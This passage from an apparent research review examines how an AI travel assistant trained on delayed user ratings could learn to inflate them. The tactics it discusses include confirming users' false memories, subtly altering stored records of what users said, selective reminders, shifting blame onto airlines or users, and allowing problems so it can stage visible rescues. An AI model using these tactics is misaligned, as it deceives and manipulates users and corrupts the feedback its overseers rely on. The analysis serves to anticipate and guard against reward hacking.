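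However, people can misremember a few sips of unfamiliar juice much more easily than two weeks abroad. Most people lack precise words for a taste and have little reason to memorize it. A traveler will remember a hotel room that was too hot to sleep in more clearly, and has probably complained about it to someone.

### A chatbot that confirms mistakes

Chan and colleagues tested whether conversation with an AI makes the misinformation effect stronger. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and randomly divided them into four groups. Before a memory test, three of the groups answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One group answered on a form, one with a scripted chatbot, and one with a chatbot that used the language model GPT-4 to comment on their answers. The fourth group received no misleading questions before the test.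 One misleading question asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to treat the false details as true. If participants said there had been a camera, it told them they were correct and explained how footage of the car could help the investigation. When one participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records. The participant later reported seeing the tattoo.

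| Before the memory test | False details accepted immediately | False details accepted after a week |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details, or 36.4%, which does not mean that the chatbot misled 36.4% of people. Much of the effect came from the questions themselves, since asking them on a written form, without a chatbot, doubled the rate. Confirmation by GPT-4 raised the rate about 10 percentage points above the scripted chatbot's (p = 0.04).

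The false memories in the GPT-4 group had not faded a week later. But people who had received no misleading questions now made nearly twice as many errors as before, so the ratio between the two groups fell from 3.4 to 1.8. The first memory test may have suggested some of the false details, because it asked, for instance, whether a robber had a tattoo. A rating questionnaire that asks about particular features of a trip could have a similar effect.

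Chan and colleagues also report that people in the GPT-4 group were about twice as confident in their false memories as people who had received no misleading questions. But the average confidence score partly measures how common false memories were. Anyone who reported a false detail scored at least 1 out of 3 for confidence, yet the group without misleading questions averaged only 0.475, so its average must include zeros for people who had no false memories.

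A travel company probably wouldn't tell its assistant to confirm travelers' mistakes, but training on ratings might teach it to. Suppose a traveler writes that the beach was five minutes from the hotel when it was ten. Agreeing and adding how convenient that was might please the traveler more than a correction would. The flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 suggests that models can become more likely to agree with users in this way.

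### Articles, photographs and the missing replications

Conversation may change what people remember more than a written message with the same false information. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article on Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI-written summary, others discussed the article with a chatbot, and a control group did neither. In both the summaries and the discussions, the AI was either honest or mixed false points with true ones.

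People who talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones. According to the paper's abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this increase was small enough to be due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested memory immediately, for articles of no personal importance to the readers.

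An assistant could also influence memory by editing a traveler's photos. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2024), 200 people looked through 24 pictures and later saw them again, either unchanged or with AI edits to 12 of them. One edit changed a woman's expression, and another changed the time of day. When asked about the originals of those 12 pictures, people who had seen no edits gave an average of 2.3 false answers, compared with 3.8 for those who had seen the edited pictures and 4.6 for those who had seen short AI-generated videos made from the edited pictures.

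The second set of images was labeled AI-enhanced, with no indication of what had changed. A similarly vague label on a holiday video might not stop travelers from remembering a gray afternoon as sunny. But participants had only two minutes to view all 24 original pictures, or about five seconds each. People usually know much more about an afternoon they spent somewhere than about a picture they saw that briefly.

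Loftus worked on all three AI experiments, which the MIT Media Lab presents as a connected series. As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication, successful or failed. Hundreds of studies support the general misinformation effect, but the evidence that an AI makes it stronger comes from one team's experiments on a few hundred people.

### When the agent keeps the record

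An agent that stores old conversations can also influence memory by telling users what they said earlier. People often fail to notice when someone misreports their choices, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiment, participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive. The researcher then secretly handed them the other photo and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made.

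People also often fail to notice when their choice between two AI responses is switched. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two responses, as paid raters do when they produce training data. Four times per person, the next page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People noticed 9% of these swaps. However, they had no personal stake in the responses and couldn't see the two side by side when they explained their choice.

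Stille and colleagues tested whether such a swap can also change what people later report about an event. Their 54 participants watched a four-minute film of a kidnapping, then marked on a 96-millimeter line how much they agreed with statements such as "The older man wears glasses". The researchers secretly used stickers to alter three of each person's answers and asked participants to explain what they had supposedly marked. Participants corrected 61% of the altered answers, often thinking they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line.

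Participants did not correct the other 39% of alterations. In a second questionnaire, 68% of their answers on those points moved toward the alteration, while only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all. The 68% includes people who moved only as far as "don't know". Participants may also have corrected the answers they remembered best, so the remaining ones might have been less stable anyway. Stille and colleagues acknowledge that, because the experiment had no delay between its steps, some participants may have wanted to stay consistent with the explanation they had just given.

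Correcting an answer did not fully protect people either. When participants marked the line again, 64% of their new marks were shifted from the original toward the altered position, although the average correction missed the original by only about 8 millimeters. Participants were also more likely to accept smaller alterations. If that holds for stored conversations, an assistant could gain more from slight changes than from obvious ones. A traveler who wrote on day 4 that the hotel was "fine" might object to a reminder that they had "adored" it, but accept one that they had "liked" it.

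Stille and colleagues suggest that people are easily misled here because they trust themselves as a source. A personal agent could benefit from that trust and from its own role in the conversation. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) argues that chatbots can act as both memory aids and conversation partners. Unlike a notebook, which only stores what its owner wrote, a chatbot can also elaborate on a mistaken memory and make it feel confirmed.

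The agent's record can also be wrong by accident. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose stored memory wrongly linked Tuesdays with doubling a total. When asked only for the total, it answered 122, even though it had recognized that 61 was correct. If a travel assistant mistakenly recorded that a user loved a hotel, it could repeat the error in every later conversation.

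A developer might not notice the effect on the training data. Wu trained models to predict people's preferences after randomly reversing some of the recorded choices. Reversing 10% of them measurably weakened the signal the models learned but lowered their accuracy by less than one percentage point. Unlike these random reversals, the influence of an agent trained on ratings would tend to raise them.

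Replacing the user's rating with a language model's might not help. Wu also told language models that they had preferred an answer they had rejected. Most models corrected the claim when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time without that reasoning, compared with 1.5% with it. A grading model that sees only part of a user's history might similarly accept the agent's account of what the user said.

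### Evidence that altered ratings don't last

Two experiments suggest that changing the record may affect a delayed rating less than the kidnapping study implies. In the first, Sagana and colleagues asked 88 people to rate the likability of 20 faces on a scale from 1 to 10, then showed each person three of their own ratings changed by three points. Participants noticed 107 of the 264 changes. The researchers then told them that some ratings had been changed, without saying which, and asked them to recall the originals.

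After this warning, people gave the altered rating in less than 3% of cases. They recalled their exact original rating about as often when the researchers had altered it (46.2%) as when they had not (45.8%). A small influence remained, since recalled ratings were off by an average of 0.53 points for faces with altered ratings and 0.27 for the others. However, participants could see the faces again and may have judged them afresh, which a traveler can't do with a holiday that is over.

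The second experiment tested how long a change in preference lasts. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, swapped some of the faces that people had chosen and asked them to explain their supposed choices. Later that day, people rated the faces they had really chosen 0.38 standard deviations above the rejected ones after a swap, compared with 0.91 without one. About two weeks later, the differences were 0.55 with a swap and 0.58 without, so the effect had disappeared. Only 25 people completed both sessions, but the result suggests that an agent would have to repeat a false reminder or send it shortly before the rating.

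### From a crime video to a holiday

People probably remember their own lives better than a film they watched once. Stille and colleagues cite a study in which researchers altered people's answers about their own past rule-breaking, and participants missed only about 10% of the changes. Attention also helps protect memories. Kalis, Dargue and Sweller (2025), in *Taking the law into your hands*, found that misleading gestures during questioning misled people less often if they had been told to pay attention to the event. A traveler pays close attention to a missed flight, so an assistant would probably have trouble persuading them that it left on time. It might more easily change their memory of the length of a taxi ride or the size of a room, because in most studies minor details are easier to change than central ones.

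A 30-day delay before the rating probably makes the problem worse. According to the research that Stille and colleagues review, misinformation has the most effect when it comes long after the event and shortly before the memory test. A message on day 29 meets both conditions. With an immediate rating, the original memory has much less time to weaken, and the user can often still read the conversation they are judging.

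A chatbot could also help protect memory by asking neutral questions soon after an event. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025) reports that mock witnesses who first gave a brief account to a chatbot did better in a later interview. In some other studies, however, early recall made people more vulnerable to later misinformation, particularly when the early questions covered the same details as the final test. A developer who wanted an accurate rating might therefore ask travelers for an open-ended account of the trip as soon as they returned, and would need to keep a copy the agent couldn't edit.

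People who read about a car accident were also less easily misled when the account seemed to come from the guilty driver or his lawyer than from an innocent bystander. Users who knew that the assistant's training rewarded high ratings might likewise be more wary of its cheerful account of the trip. None of the AI memory experiments tested telling users this. Such a disclosure would probably work best before the conversation, when users could still compare the assistant's claims with their own memory.

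It is also unclear how much a false memory would change the rating. The chatbot experiments counted false details but did not ask people to judge the quality of an experience, and it isn't obvious how remembering a detail such as a robber's tattoo would affect a rating. Suppose a traveler would score one day of a two-week trip 3 out of 10 and every other day 6. If a conversation led the traveler to remember the bad day as a 6, the average across all days would rise by only 0.2 points. But if the traveler judged the trip by the average of its worst and last days, as the German train and bus passengers seem to have judged their journeys, the rating would rise from 4.5 to 6. An agent could therefore raise its rating far more by making one terrible day seem ordinary than by planting a dozen pleasant details, although the traveler is also likely to remember the terrible day best.

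## Whether reminders of good parts make users forget bad ones

An assistant can change what a traveler remembers by choosing which true things to mention. Suppose a hotel had a lovely terrace but was on a noisy street, and the assistant keeps bringing up the terrace. The traveler will probably recall the terrace more easily after thinking about it several times. The noise may also become harder to recall because the traveler kept remembering something related to it, an effect psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting.

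According to Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012), earlier findings leave no doubt that recalling something helps people remember it in the long term. Recalling it can also make people forget related things, but this effect is smaller and depends much more on the circumstances. Most of the evidence comes from people learning word lists, and most of the rest from conversations between people, so applying it to an AI agent's messages about a holiday is an extrapolation.

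### Practicing some words and losing others

The standard experiment comes from Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994), in *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*. It had four steps:

1. Thirty-six students studied 48 words, six from each of eight categories. They saw each word next to its category, such as "Fruit Orange", for five seconds.
2. They then practiced recalling three words from each of four categories, using the category and the first two letters as a hint. They practiced each word three times.
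3. They spent 20 minutes on an unrelated reasoning task.
4. In a surprise test, they saw each category name and had 30 seconds to write down every word they remembered from it.

This creates three classes of words. In the examples below, a student has practiced "orange" but not "banana", and has practiced no tree names.

| Class of word | Example | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Orange | 73.6% |
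| Unpracticed, from a practiced category | Banana | 37.5% |
| Unpracticed, from an unpracticed category | Hickory | 48.4% |

The last row is the baseline. It shows how much students remembered after the same delay when they hadn't practiced any words in that category. Practice raised recall of the practiced words by 25 points and lowered recall of the unpracticed words in the same category by 11.

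Students tended to write down the practiced words first, which might have made the others harder to recall. In a second experiment, Anderson and colleagues therefore controlled the order by asking for one word at a time. Even when the unpracticed words came first, students recalled 77.8% of them, compared with 85.4% of similar words from unpracticed categories. This loss occurred only for common members of a category, not for rare ones.

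### How large the effect is

Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues (2014), in *Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval*, combined 512 samples from 143 papers. The average effect was 0.35 standard deviations, or about 9 percentage points of recall. It was 0.22 standard deviations (about 5 points) in studies that controlled the order of recall and 0.50 (about 11 points) in the others. The larger figure may be more relevant to ratings, because a traveler asked how a trip went can recall it in any order and will probably begin with whatever the assistant has just mentioned.

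The effect appears with videos, personality traits and autobiographical memories as well as word lists. These experiments typically measure what people can recall, but a rating also depends on how people judge what they remember.

### Two explanations

One explanation is interference. Memories that share a cue compete, and strengthening some of them makes the others less likely to win. A simple version of this account is:

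chance of recalling a memory = strength of its link to the cue ÷ total strength of all links to that cue

Suppose thinking of the hotel can bring up six memories, including one of the noise, each with a strength of 1. The chance of recalling the noise is 1 in 6. If reminders double the strength of three pleasant memories, the total strength rises to 9 and the chance falls to 1 in 9. The memory of the noise is no weaker than before, so a more specific question might still bring it back.

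The other explanation is inhibition. When someone tries to recall the terrace, the noise also starts to come to mind. The person suppresses it to find the right memory, and some of that suppression persists. On this account, the effort of recalling causes the forgetting, so reading the answer should not have the same effect.

Murayama and colleagues found more support for inhibition, but not as the only cause of forgetting. When people only reread some of the words, the effect on memory for the others was 0.07 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. When people tried to think of words to fit hints that had no answer, the forgetting was 0.28 standard deviations. But in some studies, recalling a category's name from one of its members also caused forgetting, which the inhibition account does not predict.

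Only glancing at a photo of the terrace might help the traveler remember the terrace without making them forget the noise. A question such as "What was that dish you loved on the terrace?" makes the traveler search for an answer, which could make them forget the noise even if they don't find one. An agent rewarded for high ratings could learn to ask such questions simply because they raised ratings slightly more than photos did.

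### Forgetting what someone else leaves out

Cuc, Koppel and Hirst (2007), in *Silence Is Not Golden*, tested whether one person's selective recall can make another forget. Two people studied the same material, then one recalled part of it while the other listened. Listeners later had more trouble remembering related material that the speaker had left out. This happened with word pairs, with stories and in free-flowing conversation.

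Listeners probably forget what a speaker leaves out because they silently recall the rest along with the speaker. *Selective memory retrieval in social groups* (Abel and Bäuml, 2015) reports that Cuc and colleagues found this forgetting when listeners had to check the speaker's accuracy, but not when they attended only to how fluently the speaker talked. If the same applies to an assistant's messages, a wary traveler who compares each message with their own memory could forget more when the reminders are true but selective. The same habit is a good defense against false reminders.

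Stone, Barnier and colleagues (2012), in *Forgetting Our Personal Past*, found the effect for autobiographical memories too, both emotional and unemotional. Coman, Manier and Hirst (2009) found it for people's personal memories of the September 11 attacks, including when the speaker's and listener's memories differed in their details. An assistant that wasn't on the trip, working from the traveler's messages and bookings, would also have a version of events that differs from the traveler's.

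### When reminders bring the rest back

Reminding someone of part of an event can also help them remember the rest. Abel and Bäuml had pairs of students study 15 unrelated words. They then compared how well people recalled five of the words at the start of the test and after listening to a partner recall the other ten.

| Time between study and test | Recalled at the start | Recalled after listening to a partner |
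|---|---|---|
| About 3 minutes | 39.4% | 24.4% |
| 24 hours | 21.9% | 36.3% |

The partner's recall reduced memory for the remaining words after three minutes but improved it after a day. Abel and Bäuml explain that people store information together with its setting, such as their surroundings and mood. Soon after the event, people still have that setting in mind, so the partner's recall mainly causes competition. Later they no longer have it in mind, and hearing part of the material helps them recall it. In another of their experiments, students who spent a minute imagining their childhood home before the test showed the same benefit, with recall rising from 23.8% to 38.1%.

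A message on day 29 about the best evening of a holiday could therefore backfire by reminding the traveler of the hotel, including the noise and the broken air conditioning. Selective reminders during the trip, such as a nightly question about the best part of the day, seem more likely to make the traveler forget the bad parts.

The September 11 and autobiographical studies complicate this because their participants forgot memories that were already old. Abel and Bäuml point out that the participants had recalled these memories before the selective conversation, which may have restored access to the original setting. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, an assistant could cause forgetting weeks after a trip by first getting the traveler to recall the whole trip and then discussing only the good days.

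### How long the forgetting lasts

Forgetting caused by selective recall may last a day or more. Murayama and colleagues found an average effect of only 0.09 standard deviations in tests at least 24 hours after practice. But nearly half of those samples used written passages, and recalling one part of a passage often helps people remember the rest. In the 21 samples that used other material, the effect was 0.40, about the same as without a delay.

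Storm and colleagues found forgetting that lasted a week, but it disappeared when people occasionally saw the unpracticed items again during the practice. Travelers often come across reminders of a trip's bad parts without the assistant's help, such as a photo of the building site beside the hotel, the receipt for a replacement flight, or a companion's complaint about the trip at dinner.

### Connected events and strong memories

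People are less likely to forget details that belong to a coherent whole. In experiments that varied how well the parts of a text fitted together, Murayama and colleagues found a forgetting effect of 0.25 standard deviations for poorly connected texts and 0.01 for well-connected ones. Each figure comes from only seven samples, but the difference was significant.

Many holiday memories are connected in a story. If a traveler found a wonderful restaurant because they had missed the ferry, a reminder of the dinner will probably also remind them of the ferry. A hard mattress isn't connected to the dinner in this way, so the traveler might forget it more easily. But people in the word experiments forgot less when they had studied longer, so two weeks of sleeping badly might make the mattress harder to forget.

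The evidence doesn't support a general rule that the worst memories are protected from forgetting because they are strong. In the first experiment by Anderson and colleagues, recall of common members of a category fell by 15.7 points, while recall of rare ones fell by only 6.3. On the inhibition account, memories that come to mind easily need more suppression because they interfere more. In the September 11 study, people also forgot details of an emotionally intense event.

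But a common word is strong only in that its category quickly brings it to mind, and a frightening night in a hospital abroad is a very different kind of memory. The people in the September 11 study also did not forget that the attacks had happened. A traveler would surely remember the hospital, but after several conversations about how kind the nurses were, they might be slower to recall that the assistant had given them the wrong insurance number, a mistake that could matter more to their rating of the assistant than the night itself.

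### A photo recap before the rating

Suppose the assistant sends a recap of the best days, with real photos and true captions, shortly before it asks for a rating. How much this helps the assistant depends on both effects, and the percentages from the word experiment roughly indicate their relative importance.

Suppose a traveler has six good experiences at a hotel and four bad ones, and judges the stay by the share of good ones among those they remember. Without reminders, they have a 48.4% chance of remembering each experience, so 60% of what they remember is good. If reminders raise the chance for good experiences to 73.6% and leave the bad ones alone, the share rises to 70%. If the chance for bad ones also falls to 37.5%, the share reaches 75%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from repeating the good parts, and the assistant would benefit from the reminders even if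 they didn't make the traveler forget any bad ones.

The recap could also lower the assistant's rating. In the 24-hour test by Abel and Bäuml, listening to a partner raised recall of the other words by about two-thirds. If the recap did the same for the four bad experiences, the share of good ones would fall to 58%, slightly below where it started. This estimate combines numbers from two experiments and can't predict a real rating, particularly since travelers also rely on their general impression of a trip. But the direction of the effect is uncertain, so a developer would have to measure it.

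Researchers could test this by randomly assigning travelers to receive a recap of the good days, a recap of all the days, or no recap. If those who received the good-days recap gave the highest ratings, the selective reminders would be the likely cause. The full recap would probably be the fairest option because it would help travelers remember the whole trip.

### When the assistant raises the past unasked

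Users may dislike unrequested reminders. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) studied 40 people who kept a diary with an AI companion for four months and rated each session from 1 to 7. The companion could access summaries of earlier conversations and, in some sessions, more detailed records. The researchers analyzed 1,270 sessions from 29 users, leaving out the other 11 mostly because they gave nearly the same rating every time.

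When users brought up something from an earlier conversation, their satisfaction averaged 0.09 standard deviations above their own usual level. When the companion brought up the past unasked, it averaged 0.14 below. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .086). Users continued with the companion's topic in only 30% of cases. For the eight worst-timed reminders, ratings were 0.48 standard deviations below the usual level, though with so few cases this could also be chance. In one of them, a user had just said good night when the companion brought up the user's exhaustion from caring for a sick son.

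This is weak evidence that reminders lower satisfaction. The researchers randomly varied how much the companion could remember, but not whether it brought up the past. It may have done so more often when a conversation was already going badly or the user had little to say. Only 64 reminders occurred in sessions with usable ratings, and 37 of the 40 participants were women. People may also want different things from a diary companion than from a travel assistant.

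If unrequested reminders do annoy people, training on ratings could teach an agent to send fewer of them or to wait for a natural opening. In the diary study, however, users rated sessions with well-timed reminders no higher than usual. The researchers did not compare reminders of good events with reminders of bad ones. Users also rated each session straight away, so the study did not measure how reminders affect later ratings. A photo recap might irritate a traveler on the day it arrives but still improve the rating they give the trip a week later.

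## How agents can shift credit and blame for outcomes

A traveler can remember a trip correctly and still misjudge the assistant's part in it. Suppose the assistant booked two flights with 50 minutes between them. The first landed 35 minutes late, so the traveler missed the second and lost a day of the holiday. The traveler now has to judge how bad the lost day was, who or what caused it, and whether the booking was reasonable given what the assistant knew. A sensible booking can still end in a lost day. Most flights land on time, so a careless booking usually does no harm.

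An agent could influence the last two judgments without changing what the traveler remembers about the day. Most of the evidence on how people make these judgments comes from studies in which students read about imaginary doctors and shops, so much of what follows is extrapolation.

### Good decisions and good luck

People tend to rate a decision as better if it turned out well, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had 20 students rate medical decisions from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with heart surgery that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Seven of the eight students the researchers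 asked said outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

Larger studies have confirmed the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Success raised ratings by 0.77 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.1 in the other, with either the patient or the physician making the decision. Among people who said outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64.

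Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the person judging it doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to hide it. Travelers seldom know whether the assistant checked how often a flight runs late, so a missed connection should make them somewhat more suspicious of it.

Outcome bias may also do less harm in training than in a single judgment, because luck evens out over thousands of trips. But a rating scale has a lowest score, which can hide rare disasters. A traveler who missed a wedding because of a missed connection can't give less than 1 star. Suppose travelers give 4.5 stars if they make a tight connection, 1 star if they miss it, and 4.2 stars for a route with a long wait. If 1 in 20 misses the tight connection, that route still averages 4.33 stars, which is higher than the route with the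 long wait.

People's ratings of a choice also depend on how the rejected option turned out. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 40 people rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. They rated a choice about 5 points higher when the rejected gamble would have paid less. An assistant could exploit this by telling travelers that the hotel it advised against had flooded, even though the flood has no bearing on the quality of its advice unless it had reason to expect one.

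### Taking credit and passing on blame

People also tend to credit themselves for successes and blame failures on other people or circumstances, which psychologists call self-serving attribution. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) combined 266 studies of this tendency. According to an honors thesis by Coalson, they found an average effect of 0.96 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.02), which is large for a psychological bias. *Users taking the blame*, a study of service robots, cites research that found the same tendency in people using technology.

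*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* describes a way to measure the bias in people who receive AI advice. After each result, participants rate from 1 to 7 how much it was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. The first two ratings average to an internal score and the last two to an external score. Then

bias = ½ × [(internal − external after correct answers) + (external − internal after wrong answers)]

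A positive score means that people take credit for successes and deny responsibility for failures. Travelers who did this would give the assistant too little credit for a good trip and too much blame for a bad one, so the bias alone would lower its ratings. An agent could raise its ratings by leading users to credit it for successes and blame themselves for failures.

Bendapudi and Leone (2003), in *Psychological Implications of Customer Participation in Co-Production*, tested how taking part in a service affects satisfaction with the company. They gave 124 students six stories about a customer named Pat. In one, Pat picks a hotel room with a travel agent, and then either the agent or Pat phones to reserve it. The view turns out much better than expected, much worse, or about as expected, and who made the call doesn't affect the view.

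In all six stories, when the result was better than expected, students thought Pat would be less satisfied with the company if Pat had done some of the work, so the company lost some of the credit. When the result was worse than expected, Pat's involvement made no significant difference in any of the stories, so it didn't reduce the company's share of the blame.

A second study, with 135 students, added a choice about whether to take part. Choosing to take part still reduced satisfaction after good results in five of the six stories. After bad results, it increased satisfaction with the company in four of them, presumably because Pat now shared the blame. The students read short stories and guessed how someone else would react, so the size of the effect for real customers is uncertain.

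### Sharing the risky decisions

If travelers react like these students, an agent would get the best ratings by letting the traveler make the decisions that might go wrong and making the safe ones itself. It could ask the traveler to choose between the 50-minute connection and a three-hour wait, but book the reliable hotel without asking. A missed flight would then be partly the traveler's doing, and they might also remember the connection more favorably because they chose it.

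Such a question can improve the trip, but it helps much less if the assistant doesn't say how often the first flight runs late. The traveler then shares the blame for a risk they couldn't assess.

Warnings can also shift blame. A traveler who learns that a flight arrives too late for its connection one time in five can pay for a longer layover. A line on every itinerary saying that delays may occur doesn't help anyone choose, but the assistant can point to it after any delay. Training on ratings could favor the vague warning if specific ones put travelers off and vague ones protect the assistant from blame nearly as well.

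### Forgetting whose idea it was

Credit also depends on remembering who suggested what. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested this with 184 people, who each collected 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. Half the ideas were their own and half came from a chatbot. They then added a sentence about each idea, again using the chatbot for half. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and the same for the wording.

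| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | User | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| User | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

There were only two possible answers, so 37.7% accuracy is worse than guessing. When people had put an AI's idea into their own words, they usually claimed the idea as their own. In that condition, they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Overall, people overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

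The test may exaggerate how often people forget the source of an idea. It showed participants only the sentences, and many said they had judged by writing style, so an idea in their own words looked like their own. But a traveler who has told friends about a hidden beach may similarly come to believe they found it themselves.

This confusion can raise or lower a rating. A traveler who mistakes the assistant's idea for their own will give it too little credit if the beach was wonderful and too little blame if it was filthy. Zindulka and colleagues did not test whether people are more likely to claim ideas that worked, but self-serving attribution suggests they are.

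An agent could benefit by mentioning its own part only in the successes. It might write "the beach I suggested" after a good day and "your beach day" after a bad one. Both phrases could be true if the agent and the user planned the day together.

### Excuses and apologies

When a traveler misses a connection, the assistant can truthfully say that the airline was late while leaving out its own decision to allow only 50 minutes between flights. Such excuses may be easier to believe when time has passed and several parties could be at fault. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defense. Players made a decision every minute and got their final score after up to seven minutes. They often failed to identify the decisions that had caused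 a poor result, and tended to blame one of the advisers without good reason. A traveler looking back after a month has to work out what part an assistant, an airline and perhaps a booking site each played.

Blaming others doesn't always work, though. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, cites evidence that a system keeps more of users' trust by accepting fault than by shifting the blame. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* reports the same for failures of competence. In one experiment it describes, a robot apologized either for being too timid to ask questions or for the question being too ambiguous, and taking the blame worked better for failures of logic. But *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors* notes that accepting responsibility does not always help.

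Despite these findings, an assistant's excuses might still work on travelers. When a conversation with a robot breaks down, the user can see that the robot failed, but a traveler stuck at an airport may not know that the assistant could have booked a safer connection, so blaming the airline won't sound like an excuse. An agent could learn to apologize for the mistakes users notice and blame someone else for the rest.

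Sincere-sounding apologies can also raise a rating without helping anyone. *Who's Sorry Now* cites research in which apologies with an acknowledgment and an explanation improved trust and willingness to return more than compensation alone did, though compensation may have produced more immediate satisfaction. If the same holds for delayed ratings of AI agents, an agent could earn a higher rating with a well-written apology than with a refund, even though the refund leaves the traveler better off.

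How human an assistant seems may also affect how much users blame it. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found in three studies that people blame an AI more for moral wrongs when they see it as having a mind. A missed flight isn't usually a moral wrong, but an agent might still benefit from sounding like a thoughtful companion when things go well and like an impersonal booking system when they don't.

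### When fixing a problem beats preventing it

Customers are sometimes more satisfied after a company fixes a failure than if nothing had gone wrong, which marketing researchers call the service recovery paradox. *Service Recovery Paradox* (de Matos, Henrique and Rossi, 2007) combined studies that compared customers who received an excellent recovery with customers who had no problem. Those who received the recovery were more satisfied by about a quarter of a standard deviation (correlation 0.125, 95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.217), but they were not significantly more likely to buy again or recommend the company.

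Even the effect on satisfaction depends heavily on the setting. The correlation was 0.495 in four hotel samples, but 0.044 for restaurants and −0.057 for other services. The researchers left out one study of about 48,000 people because it would have dominated the average. They expect the paradox mainly when the failure is minor, happens for the first time, seems unlikely to recur and was largely outside the company's control. They had too few studies to test these conditions.

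Recovering well from a service failure can be expensive. In *Where service recovery meets its paradox*, Edström, Nylander and colleagues (2022) asked 40 people to imagine that a hotel had double-booked their room and put them in a single with an extra bed. On average, they wanted about 80% of the price back before they would be more satisfied than with a faultless stay. A second experiment supported that figure. Someone who gets most of their money back for one cramped night may be better off, so the extra satisfaction may not all be an error.

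For an agent trained on ratings, the danger is that letting a problem happen and then solving it could score better than preventing it. Suppose travelers give 4.2 stars for a smooth trip, 4.4 after a successful rescue and 2.5 after a failed one. If q is the share of rescues that succeed, allowing the problem scores higher when

4.4q + 2.5(1 − q) > 4.2

This is true when q is above about 0.89. An assistant that is bad at fixing problems would therefore do better to prevent them, while one that can rebook almost any flight within minutes would have more reason to let them happen.

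Travelers also tend not to notice when an assistant prevents a problem. If it moves them off a flight that the airline later cancels, they may never hear about the cancellation, but they will notice if it rebooks them after a cancellation. Training could therefore teach an agent to spend less effort on checking connections in advance and more on conspicuous fixes after something goes wrong.

This strategy should work less well with repeated use. De Matos and colleagues cite evidence that customers who experience a second failure are more likely to blame the company. A traveler whose assistant rescues them on every trip will probably start to wonder why problems keep happening, but someone who travels once a year might take several years to notice the pattern.

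### An honest account of the missed connection

Suppose the assistant's booking log shows that the first flight had landed at least 30 minutes late on 6 of the previous 30 days. A route with a two-hour connection cost $40 more. The traveler had asked for something cheap, and the assistant offered only the 50-minute connection, without mentioning the delays. After the traveler missed the connecting flight, the assistant found them a seat on a flight the next morning and got the airline to pay for a hotel.

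The assistant could truthfully write that the airline was late, that the traveler had wanted a cheap route, or that it had found a new seat within minutes, but any of these would mislead on its own. An accurate account would include all three and add what the traveler couldn't know: the assistant had seen about a one-in-five risk of a missed connection, had not mentioned it, and could have avoided it for $40. The traveler could then blame the airline for the delay and the assistant for not mentioning the risk, while still crediting the assistant for finding a new seat.

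If the flight had been that late only once in the previous 300 days, the same booking would have been reasonable, and the assistant could fairly say the lost day was mostly bad luck. But with the worse record, it would owe the same explanation to a traveler who ran through the airport and caught the second flight as to one who missed it, because it took the same risk with both holidays.

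## What the timing and choice of rating requests can change

An agent can also raise its score by choosing when to ask for a rating and whom to ask. Asking a traveler when they are likely to be generous changes what that traveler says, while choosing which travelers to ask changes the average even if nobody's opinion changes. The evidence suggests that choosing whom to ask has a much larger effect. Most of this evidence comes from online reviews and surveys in which no AI agent did the asking, so applying it to a travel assistant is an extrapolation.

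### Asking sooner or later

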